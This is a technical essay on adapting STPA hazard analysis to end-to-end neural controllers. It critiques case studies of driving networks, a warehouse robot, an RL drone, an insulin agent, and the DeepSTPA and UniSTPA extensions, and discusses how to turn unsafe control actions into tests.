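Much of the fourth step of STPA never depended on the inside of the controller, although the merger has so far looked very damaging to that step. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024), the analyst begins with four broad classes of scenario and looks for detailed causes only afterwards. Thomas developed the procedure partly in response to a complaint that building scenarios felt ad hoc, while finding unsafe control actions worked well.

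For the unsafe control action "the network does not command braking when the car is closing on a slower vehicle", the classes are:

| Class | Scenario | What the analyst compares |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe controller behaviour | The sensor data correctly show the slower vehicle, but the network does not command braking | Sensor data and command sent |
| Unsafe feedback | The slower vehicle is there, but the sensor data do not adequately show it | True situation and sensor data |
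| Unsafe control path | The network commands braking, but the brakes do not receive the command | Command sent and command received |
| Unsafe process behaviour | The brakes receive the command, but the car does not slow | Command received and the car's motion |

Everything in the last column lies at or outside the network's boundary, so all four classes can still be told apart after the merger. So can the sixteen templates that Thomas gets by crossing the four classes with the four types of unsafe control action. The classes also keep their coverage, because an analyst can follow the signals round the loop, starting from the true situation, and the first one that goes wrong determines the class.

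In this procedure, the analyst also looks for solutions before refining the scenarios. In one scenario, the Mars lander's touchdown input correctly shows that it is in the air, but the software cuts the engines anyway. From this scenario, Thomas derives the requirement that the software must prevent engine cutoff unless there is an active landing indication. The analyst can derive this requirement without knowing why the software would make the mistake.

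The evidence for the procedure is encouraging but comes mainly from its developer. In the tutorial *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, Thomas (2024) lists trials over eight years in nuclear power, aviation, cars and software, and reports that each found scenarios people had previously overlooked. The procedure takes longer to teach, and Thomas is unsure whether it takes longer to carry out. A second careful analysis by any method might also have found something new, so these trials do not show how much the four classes contributed.

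Cameras make it harder to tell unsafe feedback from unsafe controller behaviour. If a range sensor reports 60 metres when the gap is 40, the feedback is wrong, and anyone can check this. But a camera image contains no distance reading to check. If spray half hides the lorry, the analyst has to decide whether the image "adequately" shows it, perhaps by asking whether a person could find the lorry in the recording. If the image does show it adequately, the cause is unsafe controller behaviour; otherwise it is unsafe feedback.

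How a cause is classified also depends on where the analyst draws the controller's boundary. Suppose perception misreads a clear image and reports the wrong gap. If perception and planning have separate boxes, the mistake counts as bad feedback to the planner. In a merged network, the same mistake counts as unsafe controller behaviour, because the box received good data. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) apply Thomas's classes to AI coding agents in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. They warn that deciding what counts as a controller is a matter of judgement and that analysts will differ. Analysts should therefore not use counts of scenarios by class to compare a merged system with a modular one.

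### What is lost inside the box

The analysis suffers when the analyst breaks unsafe controller behaviour down into possible causes. Thomas lists six places to look for a cause: the controller's responsibilities, its control algorithm, its process model, its interpretation of inputs, its internal modes, and other inputs that conflict with the correct one.

In a monolithic network, F combines the control algorithm, the process model and the interpretation of inputs. An analyst can write "the network misreads the lorry as a vehicle in the next lane", but cannot show from inputs and outputs alone that this happened. The analyst can still list responsibilities as duties that the developer assigned. Modes can still be identified if ordinary software sets them, as with openpilot's Chill and Experimental modes, but not if they exist only as patterns in the network's memory.

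An engineer can still fully distinguish causes that come from other inputs. For example, they can show the network the same lorry with and without an old lane-change request and see whether the request stops the network from braking. Thomas's stopping rule suits this work because it ends the refinement at the controller's boundary, once the analyst has identified which inputs would produce the unsafe action. For a merged network, the analyst goes directly from the action to the inputs, skipping the mechanism between them.

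*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) lists causes under separate headings for the process model and the control algorithm. Its controllers are people, such as the staff of a company that runs an AI system, and the AI is part of the process they control. The paper leaves automated AI controllers out of scope, so it doesn't show how to keep the two kinds of cause apart when the controller is an AI.

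The division between process model and control algorithm works well for people. Barrett and colleagues' process-model causes include a controller who overestimates what the AI can do. Their control-algorithm causes include a controller who knows that the AI should be switched off but is unwilling to do it because the business depends on it. The division would work equally well for a driver supervising a driving network. A driver who thinks the car will stop for a stationary lorry has a wrong process model. One who knows that it may not, and looks at a phone anyway, has a flawed control algorithm. An investigator can ask the driver which it was, although the answer may not be honest.

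Barrett and colleagues define an AI controller's process model, in one sentence, as its understanding of how the controlled process works, based on its training. This definition does not separate the braking car's process model from its braking rule, because the same training produced both. It also leaves out the current state of the process, which STPA counts as part of a process model. Training may teach a network how quickly cars slow on wet roads, but the network gets the gap to a particular lorry from its cameras, a moment before it has to act.

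One reason Barrett and colleagues give for using STPA is that people, like AI systems, are somewhat inscrutable black boxes. That's fair, since STPA has always dealt with controllers whose inner workings nobody can inspect. But a pilot can describe what the instruments seemed to show, so a driving network is more like the monkey than the pilot.

### A warehouse robot whose perception is still separate

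*Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) shows how useful a separate perception component is in practice. Gianpiero Negri, who leads robotics safety at Amazon Robotics, presented the analysis at MIT in March 2026. It covers a robot that carries goods through a warehouse at up to 2 metres per second, around the clock and among human workers. The robot's perception component combines data from lidar and a depth camera, and sends a "world state" to a path planner and a motion controller.

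Negri lists nine unsafe control actions. Six belong to the motion controller: a stop command that is missing, late or held too long, a premature command to move again, and a speed reduction that is missing or inadequate. One belongs to the path planner, which fails to reroute the robot away from a restricted zone. The last two concern the perception component's "World State Update". In one, the robot's estimate of its position is off by more than 0.2 metres. In the other, an unfamiliar input produces a confident but wrong classification.

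Suppose Amazon replaced all of these components with one network that turned sensor data into wheel commands. The analyst could keep the motion controller's six rows and assign them to the network. Negri includes internal causes in some of the contexts, such as "no proximity-based speed policy in process model". The analyst would need to move these to the loss scenarios, where they belong anyway under the handbook's method. The path planner's row would become "the network drives the robot into a restricted zone".

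Both world-state rows would disappear, since no such message would leave the network. A world-state update informs the planner but does not command anything, so an analyst could equally treat it as unsafe feedback to the planner. But listing it separately led Negri to requirements for perception, and an analyst of the merged robot would have no row to prompt such requirements.

With a merged network, an analyst can still identify the cause in some loss scenarios but not others. In one scenario, a passing robot blocks the lidar for 67 milliseconds, about two scans, and a person steps into the blind spot. The person would be missing from the recorded lidar data, so the analyst could still identify unsafe feedback. In another, the training data did not prepare the robot for workers in yellow vests. If perception is separate, an engineer can check whether the worker appears in the logged world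 state. With a merged network, the engineer could change the vests and establish that yellow matters, but not whether the network fails to pick out people in yellow or has learned that they step aside.

Negri derives eight safety requirements from the analysis. The right-hand column below considers how one could test each of them on the merged robot.

| Requirement in Negri's analysis | Test on a merged robot |
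|---|---|
| Command a stop within 100 ms of detecting a person within braking distance | Reword: start the clock when the person comes within braking distance |
| Detect at least 98% of hazards across 50,000 scenarios | Only by counting safe responses, which is a different measure |
| Slow to 0.5 m/s within 2 seconds of unfamiliar input, drift or degradation | Yes, by feeding in faults |
| Still detect people if one sensor fails | Reword: still stop for people |
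| At least 95% of safety interventions succeed | Yes |
| Receiver acknowledges safety commands within 10 ms | Yes, since this concerns the control path |
| Keep the position estimate within 0.2 m and the speed estimate within 0.1 m/s | No |
| Give the operator live safety measures | Partly, without the position error |

For the position requirement, Negri proposes comparing the robot's estimate with its true position and accepting the estimate if the error is below 0.2 metres in 99% of measurements. This is looser than the requirement, which applies "at all times". A robot that works day and night could exceed the limit for about 14 minutes a day and still pass. The merged robot may have no position estimate to compare. A tester could measure how far it strays from its route, but that wouldn't show whether it had misjudged its position or chosen a poor path.

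The requirements also shape a proposed runtime monitor, which Negri calls the Runtime Safety Supervisor, that sits between the human operator and the robot's navigation. One part checks for unfamiliar inputs, drift, delays and failing sensors, another predicts how the situation will develop, and a third can change the robot's mode, slow it down or stop it. The original design only allowed the robot to carry on or make an emergency stop. According to Negri's slides, the new architecture satisfies all eight requirements, but it is still in development, and as of March a first 30-day trial with ten robots had not been scheduled.

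Most of the supervisor's checks could work with a merged network, because delays, sensor faults and many unfamiliar inputs can be detected from outside the network. The check on position error could not work as it does now. Amazon could train the network to output a position estimate for the supervisor to check, but the network might not use that estimate to steer, just as openpilot's policy does not use the displayed lane lines.

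## Analysing the network as one opaque controller

An analyst can carry out STPA using only the network's inputs and outputs, although Kou and colleagues object to treating the network as a single box. The closest precedent is the way STPA treats human operators.

### Pilots as a precedent

Leveson and Thomas use the same kind of table to list unsafe control actions by pilots and by computers. In one entry, the crew does not switch off an aircraft's automatic brake controller when the brakes behave abnormally. An analyst can write this entry without knowing what the crew was thinking, because it contains only an action and the actual state of the aircraft. "The network does not command braking when the car is closing on a slower vehicle" has the same form.

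They also explain the crew's inaction without relying on what the crew thought. When a fault indication came on, the crew left the controller running because switching it off was not in the operating procedures. An airline can correct its procedures. For a network, the nearest equivalents of procedures and pilot training are the training data and the score the network is trained to improve.

In an appendix on finding causes, Leveson and Thomas put a pilot's mental processing and choice of action into one component, because they thought that modelling the two separately might lose important interactions between them. This is only a partial precedent for analysing a network as one controller, because the same diagram shows the pilot's mental models separately, one each for the aircraft, the automation, the environment and other controllers. The analyst has to suggest how each model might be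 wrong, preferably with help from a human factors expert.

STPA offers little guidance even on why people behave as they do, as France (2017) wrote in a master's thesis at MIT. France proposed an extension in which the analyst asks why an unsafe action might have seemed appropriate at the time. An analyst can similarly ask what in a network's training made the unsafe action score well. In the copycat problem, for example, repeating the last action was nearly always right in the training data.

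The comparison with people has limits. People are alike enough that a weakness seen in one pilot, such as relying too much on the autopilot, will probably appear in others. Two driving networks with different training may share few weaknesses, so analysts have less general knowledge to draw on. But an engineer can run copies of a network through the same ten seconds thousands of times, changing one detail each time. Nobody can do that with a pilot, who would remember the earlier runs.

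### From unsafe control actions to tests

Suppose the network in the braking car outputs a desired acceleration twenty times a second. It always outputs some number, so "the network does not command braking" really means that the number is zero, positive or not negative enough. For commands that carry a value, Leveson and Thomas advise checking whether the value could be too small, too large or in the wrong direction. The analyst can then write the unsafe control action in the units of the output: the network commands less than 2.8 metres per second squared of braking when the car is 40 metres behind a lorry and closing at 15 metres per second. (The figure is 15²/(2 × 40), the steady braking that just avoids contact if the lorry keeps its speed.)

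A tester can set up the context because it is a fact about the world. It is easy to put a lorry 40 metres ahead, but there is no direct way to make the network misjudge the distance. The analyst should keep the entry even if the driver or a runtime monitor would probably catch the mistake. STPA is a worst-case method, and Leveson and Thomas do not allow analysts to remove an unsafe control action from the table because a safeguard exists.

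Three entries for the braking car might lead to these tests:

| Unsafe control action | Facts the tester sets | Details the tester varies | The network fails if it commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little braking behind a slower vehicle | Gap 40 m, closing at 15 m/s | Type of vehicle, light, spray, an old lane-change request | Less than 2.8 m/s² of braking |
| Hard braking on a clear road | Nothing ahead for 200 m, another car 15 m behind | Shadows, bridges, road signs | More than 2 m/s² of braking |
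| Brakes released too soon | Gap 15 m, still closing at 5 m/s | How long the vehicle ahead has been in view | Less than 0.8 m/s² of braking |

The third column takes the place of looking inside the controller. When the sensor data correctly show the lorry but the network does not brake, the tester looks for the reason by changing the other inputs one at a time and seeing which of them restores the braking. With readable software, the analyst could look for the reason in the code. Thomas offers a model of the controller's internals only to help analysts who run out of ideas, so the procedure still works without one.

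A tester can also measure the braking rule the car appears to follow, even though nobody can read it in the network. At each closing speed, the tester shortens the gap metre by metre and notes where braking begins. If braking begins at 45 metres at a closing speed of 15 metres per second, and at 30 metres at 10 metres per second, the car behaves as though it had a three-second rule. These measurements show whether the car brakes in time but, as with the car that braked at 32 metres, they do not reveal which combination of perception and braking rule produces the behaviour.

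### RL-STPA and a drone in a simulated forest

*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of analysis to a network trained by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a network tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward at each step. Training adjusts it towards actions that bring more reward over time.

Their trained policy flies a simulated quadcopter that delivers a package in a forest. The drone carries lidar, satellite positioning and motion sensors. It may fly at up to 15 metres per second, must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles and must leave the package within 0.5 metres of the target. There are three hazards:

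- H-1: the drone violates the minimum separation from obstacles.
- H-2: the drone does not reach its destination.
- H-3: the drone does not recover from an excessive manoeuvre.

Senczyszyn and colleagues trained the policy on the whole mission for 20 million time steps. Analysing every possible combination of state and action at once would have been impractical, so they split the mission into three phases: take-off and flight to the forest, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. They tested the undivided network on one phase at a time and published results for obstacle avoidance.

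In each test flight, the drone started at a fixed distance from an obstacle and had to reach the same distance on the other side. Each condition had 20 flights. The last column below, which is not from the paper, gives the true success rates that would fit each result reasonably well.

| Condition | Successful flights out of 20 | Range of true success rates |
|---|---|---|
| One tree, no wind | 20 (100%) | 86% or more |
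| One tree, wind 2.25 m/s | 20 (100%) | 86% or more |
| One tree, wind 4.5 m/s | 19 (95%) | 76% to 99% |
| One tree, wind 9 m/s | 11 (55%) | 34% to 74% |
| One tree, wind 18 m/s | 8 (40%) | 22% to 61% |
| Three trees, no wind | 18 (90%) | 70% to 97% |

Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude from these results that the policy is safe to deploy in conditions close to those of its original training, with wind of up to 4.5 metres per second and obstacles that do not vary in size. They propose further training for more general conditions.

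### What twenty flights can show

The ranges are wide because 20 flights are few. A policy that fails 14% of the time would still complete 20 flights in a row about one time in twenty, since 0.86 multiplied by itself 20 times is about 0.05. So a perfect score doesn't rule out a failure rate of 14%. (The other ranges are ordinary 95% confidence intervals.)

Successes fell from 19 to 11 as the wind rose from 4.5 to 9 metres per second, which would be very unlikely if wind made no difference. The further fall to 8 in the strongest wind could easily be chance, and so could the two failures among three trees. The tests are therefore much stronger evidence that moderate wind is dangerous for this policy than that light wind is safe.

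Even if a drone in a forest had a 95% chance of passing each tree, independently of the others, it would get past ten trees only about 60% of the time. A test of one phase therefore needs a pass mark that allows for how often the phase occurs in a mission.

A tester would need about 3,000 flights without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that fewer than one flight in a thousand fails. That is a lot for a real drone, but not for a simulator. If a flight took 500 time steps, 3,000 flights would take 1.5 million steps, less than a tenth of the number used in training.

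The flights also have to differ from one another in the ways that real flights would. A tester learns less from twenty flights with the same tree, starting point and wind than from twenty in which these vary. If the policy and the simulator had no randomness, the flights with the same setup would be identical. The 86% applies only to flights like those tested, not to flights with thinner trees, a faster approach or gusts. A real forest has trees of many sizes, so much of the policy's intended mission falls outside the conditions in which it counts as safe.

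The measure of success is a more serious problem. With one tree and no wind, the drone scored 100% because it reached the other side each time, even though it came closer to the tree than the minimum separation, which is hazard H-1. A near miss counts against the policy even in still air, because worse conditions could turn it into a collision. For example, a gust that pushed the drone sideways at 1 metre per second would carry it 0.25 metres in a quarter of a second.

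Senczyszyn and colleagues noticed the violations and changed the reward to penalise them. They also added training stages of 3 million steps at each wind level. But they did not publish results for the retrained policy, and their conclusion about safe deployment is about the original one. A better test would count a flight as successful only if the drone reached the other side and kept its distance throughout. By that measure, the original policy would have scored below 100% even without wind.

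### Did the policy choose badly, or could the drone not comply?

An unsafe command and a drone's inability to carry out a safe one can both lower the success rate, so the rate alone cannot be used to distinguish them. The strongest wind, 18 metres per second, is faster than the drone's speed limit of 15. If that limit reflects how fast the drone can move through the air, the drone could not have held its position against the wind, whatever the policy commanded. Thomas would class this as unsafe process behaviour, but would class steering too weakly as unsafe controller behaviour.

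Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute the failures at 9 metres per second mainly to the policy, which they say avoided the tree sometimes too weakly and sometimes too strongly. They judged this from the drone's path, which doesn't show what the policy commanded. Checking their judgement would require comparing the path with the recorded commands. Flying the same course with a conventional controller that receives wind data would provide another check. If that controller regularly cleared the tree, the learned policy failed to issue a safe command that was available.

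Neither check requires access to the network's internals. Both would also be useful before retraining, because more training in high wind won't help a drone that lacks the power to fly in it.

### An action that the policy does not send

The table of unsafe control actions in *RL-STPA* has a single control action, "Obstacle Avoidance". Its entries include the policy not providing this action when approaching an obstacle and providing it when there is no obstacle. But a drone policy has no such command. Its output might be four rotor speeds or a desired velocity, and Senczyszyn and colleagues do not specify which. They acknowledge that the network's individual control actions are "not necessarily specified" and suggest that "Unsafe Agent Actions" might be a better name than "unsafe control actions".

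The handbook offers some support for broad labels, since an analyst may start with an action such as a climb manoeuvre and refine it later into pitch and thrust. The drone analysis never refined its labels, so an analyst can't tell from a log whether the policy "provided obstacle avoidance". Suppose the drone turns left and passes a tree. It may have turned in response to the tree or simply because the target was on the left. To decide, the analyst has to assume that some of the network's behaviour is for avoiding obstacles and some for reaching the target, but the analysis was supposed to avoid dividing the network by function.

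If the output were a desired velocity, the entry could read, "The policy commands a velocity that would take the drone within 0.25 metres of a tree." A tester can check this from the command and the positions of the drone and the tree, without guessing the purpose of the turn. This wording also covers turns that are too strong. The original table covered only avoidance that was too weak, although both kinds of error occurred in the wind tests.

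Splitting the mission into phases is a sounder idea, as long as the boundaries depend on facts such as the drone's position and height. "Over the forest" is such a phase, but "obstacle avoidance" is a function, and the drone may need it just as much next to the landing site. Senczyszyn and colleagues also suggest grouping moments when the network's internal activations are similar. That might be useful, but it requires looking inside the network, so the analysis would no longer treat the network as opaque.

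The three phases come from studying successful flights, so they omit anything that happens only when a flight goes wrong, such as recovering from a violent gust or abandoning a landing. Hazard H-3 is about failing to recover, but there is no recovery phase in which to test for it.

Testing phases separately can also miss problems at the transitions between them. A drone that leaves open air at full speed may reach the first tree fast and steeply tilted, a condition that may never occur in tests that always start from the same prepared position. It would be safer to fly many complete missions, save the drone's state (and the network's memory, if it has one) as each phase begins, and start the phase tests from those saved states.

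### Insulin doses from a learned controller

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) presents PHASE, an adaptation of STPA to AI systems. One of the paper's three case studies is an artificial pancreas, which measures a diabetes patient's glucose level and injects insulin automatically. Researchers in Canada are developing a reinforcement learning agent to choose doses for individual patients.

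In the control structure, the agent is one box. It receives readings from a glucose monitor and sends two commands to the pump: how much insulin to deliver and when. The patient has no direct way to correct the agent or the pump. The two hazards are a dose larger than the patient needs and a dose that is too small, and the analysis produced a list of 17 unsafe control actions. Unlike "obstacle avoidance", the two commands are actual outputs of the agent, so anyone with the pump's log can check them.

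The summary of these unsafe control actions is less useful to a tester. For example, it lists the agent setting too large a dose and causing dangerously low glucose, but omits the context that makes the dose too large. A more testable version would be: "The agent sets a full meal dose when the patient's glucose is already falling and earlier insulin is still acting." A tester can set up that situation in a patient simulator and check the dose.

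Rismani and colleagues then list seven loss scenarios. Five concern the glucose monitor or the pump, such as a monitor that takes readings more or less often than expected. That scenario is easy to test on an opaque agent. Suppose the agent learned from readings five minutes apart but now receives them every ten minutes. If glucose is rising by 1 milligram per decilitre each minute, successive readings differ by 10 instead of 5. An agent that relies on the difference would respond as if glucose were rising twice as fast, and might give too much insulin.

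The remaining two scenarios are improper design and training of the agent, and an improper reward function. Both trace a wrong dose to the people who built the agent, without describing what happens inside it when it sets that dose. Rismani and colleagues analyse those people in a second control structure, where the developer is the controller and chooses, among other things, the reward, the agent's inputs and the simulated patients for training. An unsafe choice might be a reward that favours a quick fall in glucose over the patient's long-term health, or a set of simulated patients that leaves out some groups.

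They draw the boundaries this way because developers control the data and the design but not what a model learns from them. Like tracing a pilot's mistake to a gap in the airline's procedures, this approach identifies a cause that somebody can fix. It may also be fairly quick. In another case study, on image generators, the lead author needed 10 to 12 hours for each of the three analyses.

But the second control structure does not explain a particular overdose. A poor reward, a missing input and an unrepresentative set of patients could all produce the same wrong dose. To find out which was responsible, developers would have to correct one of them, train the agent again and repeat the case. Two training runs with the same settings may produce agents that behave differently, so developers would need to train several agents with the correction and several without it before concluding that the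 correction changed the dose.

Rismani and colleagues also call the agent's map of its environment its process model, and its reward model its control algorithm. The second label is wrong if it refers to the reward function used in training, which only scores doses. The control algorithm is the trained policy, which turns glucose readings into doses and can be wrong even when the reward is right. For instance, the reward might correctly penalise high glucose after meals, but if training included few fatty meals, which raise glucose slowly, the agent might still give insulin too early. An analyst who checked only the reward function would miss this error.

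PHASE adds a class of loss scenario for systems whose capabilities change through retraining, updates or wider use. The handbook already includes control algorithms that become inadequate over time, so the idea is less new than Rismani and colleagues suggest, but it matters here because test results apply to the version of the network that the tester ran. If an agent keeps learning from its patient after leaving the laboratory, last month's results may no longer describe it, and somebody has to decide how much it can change before the tests must be repeated.

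### Causes that stay in the box

An opaque-controller analysis can find the conditions in which a network acts unsafely, such as moderate wind for the drone, as well as the inputs that contribute and faults in the sensors and actuators. But Leveson and Thomas tell analysts not to stop at "flawed process model" when explaining an unsafe action, because that gives an engineer too little information to prevent it. "The policy steers too weakly in wind" is also too vague, because the policy may have estimated the drone's sideways drift incorrectly, or estimated it correctly and responded too gently. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that they can find correlations between conditions and failures, but causal understanding of the network's decisions remains limited.

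The proposed remedy, more training in wind, might work in either case. An explanation would still help an engineer predict what happens in untested conditions. If the policy misjudges drift, for example, it will probably also miss the landing site in a crosswind. Without an explanation, the engineer has to test each condition.

Testing every combination of conditions is rarely practical. *RL-STPA* proposes eight kinds of disturbance, including sensor noise, blocked vision, slow actuators, fog and moving obstacles. With five levels of each, there are 390,625 combinations, and flying each one 20 times would take about 7.8 million flights. Senczyszyn and colleagues suggest concentrating the tests on the most critical regions, but those regions are hard to identify without some idea of how the network works.

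## Dividing the network into functions on paper

One way to form such an idea is to divide the network on paper into functions such as perception and planning, and to look for causes in each. Senczyszyn and colleagues treated the drone's network as a single unit, but some analysts of driving systems have divided theirs, mainly to help engineers work out what to change. From "The network does not brake for a piece of tyre on the motorway", an engineer can learn what is wrong but not how to fix it. The training drives may have contained few pieces of tyre, the people who labelled the images may have left them unmarked, or the training score may have given so little weight to rare obstacles that missing them barely affected it. The remedies are new recordings, better labels and a different score, respectively, but an analyst who treats the network as a single unit has nowhere to record which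 one applies.

*Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), a survey of how driving systems predict other road users' movements, makes a similar case for modular end-to-end models, in which developers can train the intermediate tasks and understand failures better. It also says that omitting intermediate tasks has an advantage, because nobody has to annotate their outputs. That saves a lot of work but leaves an analyst with no labels to check and no intermediate output to compare with what was on the road.

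### DeepSTPA and the layers of a braking network

The idea of extending STPA into the network goes back to DeepSTPA, which Qi and colleagues proposed in 2023. Their survey of earlier uses of STPA on systems that contain machine learning narrowed 144 papers to 31, nearly all of which modelled only the system in operation. DeepSTPA therefore adds control loops for collecting data and training the model. It also extends the control structure down to the individual layers of the network. Qi and colleagues compared it with ordinary STPA on an automatic emergency brake.

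One of the unsafe control actions in the braking case concerns the kernel size and stride of a convolutional layer, a type common in networks that process images. The layer slides a small window, the kernel, across the image and combines the pixels under it. The stride is the number of pixels the window moves each time. The concern is reasonable because a layer with a large stride may miss a small or distant pedestrian.

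But the braking network in the case has no convolutional layer. *Autonomous Braking System via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chae, Kang and colleagues, 2017) describes a network whose input is 15 numbers rather than an image. For each of the last five time steps, it receives the car's speed and two numbers for the pedestrian's relative position. The input passes through five fully connected hidden layers of 100, 70, 50, 70 and 100 units, and the network outputs four numbers that rate no braking and three strengths of braking. The entry about kernel size and stride describes a typical vision network and does not apply here. An analyst who copied it into a hazard log would send an engineer to look for settings that this network does not have.

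Even a correct list of layers would not show what each layer does. The number of units in each layer gives an analyst no grounds for calling everything before the narrow middle layer "perception" and everything after it "planning". The only division Chae and colleagues designed is at the input, where the network receives the pedestrian's position after something else has computed it.

The other half of DeepSTPA, the loops for training, suits this network much better. During training, the software stored past time steps in a memory of 10,000 and drew 32 of them at random for each update. Collisions were rare, so they were seldom drawn, and learning was unstable. Chae and colleagues added a "trauma memory" of 1,000 time steps connected with collisions and drew 10 more examples from it for each update. The total reward then settled after about 2,000 simulated encounters, whereas it kept fluctuating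 without the trauma memory.

In STPA terms, the developer is the controller, choosing the training examples is the control action, and that action is unsafe when it supplies too few examples of collisions. This identifies a specific cause and remedy without dividing the network into functions.

An analyst can examine the reward in the same way. The agent loses 100 + 0.01v² points for a collision at speed v, measured in metres per second. Chae and colleagues included the speed term so that the car would slow down even when it could no longer avoid the pedestrian. Yet the agent loses 102.8 points for a collision at 60 kilometres per hour and 100.1 points for one at 10 kilometres per hour, so the penalty for a probably fatal impact is barely larger than the penalty for a much milder one. The analyst could write a loss scenario from these figures alone, but would still need to test it, because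 in the simulations the agent did brake fully before the collisions it could not avoid.

### UniSTPA and the small obstacle

Kou and colleagues developed the same two extensions further in UniSTPA. Their example is a Level 3 highway function, which drives the car under set conditions but may ask the driver to take over. They follow it through five stages and list 14 representative unsafe control actions, only three of which concern the car on the road.

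| Stage | Unsafe control actions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | 2 | The chosen scenes leave out vehicles weaving across each other near ramps |
| Data preparation | 3 | The map does not fully mark temporary speed limits at roadworks |
| Closed-loop training | 4 | The optimisation favours fast cruising over safe merging |
| Verification | 2 | The evaluator scores emergency manoeuvres too highly |
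| Deployment | 3 | The system does not ask the driver to take over when it leaves its operating conditions |

"Closed-loop" means that the model drives in a simulated environment that responds to its actions and returns the new situation. In this stage, Kou and colleagues draw the boxes that divide the model into functions.

One of the training entries is that the perception module does not adequately detect small obstacles, such as debris or fallen cargo, on the road surface. Kou and colleagues link it to two hazards: the car leaves its correct lane position, or does not keep a safe distance. They then give three causes:

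- The highway training data contain too few small obstacles.
- The labels for small objects in high-speed scenes are of poor quality.
- The network's architecture limits how well it extracts the features of small moving objects.

The developers must build a dedicated dataset for small obstacles on fast roads, with labelling standards, to address the first two causes. They must also change the architecture to extract features at several scales, which addresses the third.

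This is far more useful to an engineer than "the network does not brake for debris". One person can count the small obstacles in the data, and another can check a sample of labels against the images. Engineers can also check the architecture. Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 105 metres to stop. With the camera from the minibus test, an object 0.3 metres wide spans about 3 pixels at that distance. If the early layers reduce the image to a grid eight times coarser, the object fills less than half the width of one cell. Here, unlike in the braking network, a layer's stride is an actual setting that could explain a failure.

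The calculation also shows that the requirements cannot be tested, because they do not state how small an obstacle the car must detect or from how far away. "Detect any object at least 0.3 metres wide from 105 metres" would be testable. The third cause and its requirement also refer only to moving objects, whereas most debris lies still.

A more basic problem is that the chain starts with poor detection of debris, which is a property of the trained module, not a control action. On the road, it would be a cause of the car not braking. To treat it as part of development, the analyst could write, "The developers accept the perception module for highway use when it still misses small obstacles."

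The three causes in UniSTPA explain why the module is poor. With the new wording, the analyst also has to explain why the developers accepted it. Perhaps their test drives contained as little debris as their training drives, so the module scored well. Perhaps the people who collected the data never heard which objects the model missed. Rismani and colleagues found that kind of missing feedback between teams in all three of their case studies. An analyst can easily overlook it when a chain begins inside the network.

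### Separating the two gains

Kou and colleagues write that they would have missed most of their 14 entries if they had applied STPA only to operation. That is plausible, although they did not publish an operation-only analysis of the same car for comparison. But they present two changes together, adding stages other than operation and dividing the model into functions, and most of the benefit in their table comes from the added stages.

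Eleven of the 14 entries concern work done before deployment. Eight of these would read the same if the model were a single box, because developers can leave weaving traffic out of the scenes, fail to update a map or set a validator too leniently whatever is inside the network. The eight include the training entry about fast cruising, which concerns the score for the whole model. The other three training entries name an internal module. The 14 are a selection, so the proportions might differ in a full analysis, but it would still contain both kinds of entry.

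Rismani and colleagues provide independent evidence that the stages are useful on their own. They drew nine control diagrams for their three systems, with separate diagrams for stages such as preparing data, developing the model and using it. None of the diagrams depended on dividing a model into functions.

To see what the internal boxes add, an analyst can rewrite the three remaining entries without them.

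| Entry in UniSTPA | The same problem with one box | What an internal box could add |
|---|---|---|
| Perception does not adequately detect small obstacles | The network does not brake or steer away when debris lies in the lane | Whether the debris appears in perception's output |
| Navigation misreads instructions at complex interchanges | The network takes the wrong branch | Whether the chosen branch was already wrong when it left the navigation module |
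| Prediction and planning misjudge other vehicles' intentions to change lane | The network brakes too late when a car cuts in | Whether the prediction was wrong, if the module outputs one |

The problems all remain in the one-box column, and a tester could set up each of them, but the analyst loses one way to decide what to repair. Suppose the car drives over debris in 100 simulated runs. If perception's log shows no debris in 70 of them, a new dataset may help. In the other 30, the log shows the debris, but the car drove over it anyway. More labelled debris would probably not help there, and the analyst should look at how the planner learned to treat debris.

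The last row shows how easily an analyst can draw a box for a function that the design doesn't separate. Kou and colleagues draw prediction and planning as one module. An analyst who logs only what enters and leaves that module can't tell a wrong prediction from a bad plan unless the developers also make it output its predictions. Two of the four causes they give for this entry are still useful: too few complex lane changes in the training data, and a score that gives too little weight to lane-change prediction. But the second can apply only if training scores the predictions separately, so an analyst should ask the developers whether it does.

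Kou and colleagues also make little use of the boxes in deployment, where they describe the end-to-end model as the controller that commands the steering and brakes. Their three deployment entries concern lenient safety thresholds, a delay in carrying out an emergency command and a missing takeover request. None of the 14 entries in the table is a wrong steering or braking command from the model, which is the action the internal boxes would most help to explain. Zimmermann's analysis of openpilot has the same omission.

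### What the boxes rest on

UniSTPA's internal boxes correspond to parts of the design because Kou and colleagues restrict the method to modular end-to-end models. In a monolithic model, the same boxes would reflect only the analyst's idea of how driving works. Even so, Kou and colleagues analysed the UniSTPA case only on paper. They did not train a model, look for the listed causes in one, or check whether the requirements prevented the hazards.

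Designers disagree about where the boundary between perception and planning should lie, and whether there should be one. *MOJITO* (2026) criticises one-way designs, in which perception passes a compact summary to the planner, and calls for information to flow in both directions. In *Perception in Plan* (2025), the model builds its trajectory step by step and runs perception again at each step, concentrating on the areas around possible paths. An analyst who drew this model with a single arrow from perception to planning would miss that the plan can cause detection errors. For example, if the model begins to plan a move into the left lane, it might concentrate on that lane and overlook debris in its current lane.

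Other work favours a narrower link between perception and the planner. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) reports that compressing perception's output before it reaches the planner made driving considerably more robust in closed-loop tests. The analyst can still draw a clear boundary between the two, but compression does not make the information that crosses it readable, because a short list of learned numbers can be as hard to interpret as a long one.

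Even a readable interface does not show how the planner uses the information. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this in SparseDrive, whose perception component passes detected objects, with their positions, speeds and types, to a planner. The test removed the objects one at a time and measured how much the planned path changed. Across 81 moments of recorded driving, removing an object that could physically affect the car changed the plan about 9.5 times as much, on average, as removing one that could not. This is good evidence that the planner usually relies on the right objects.

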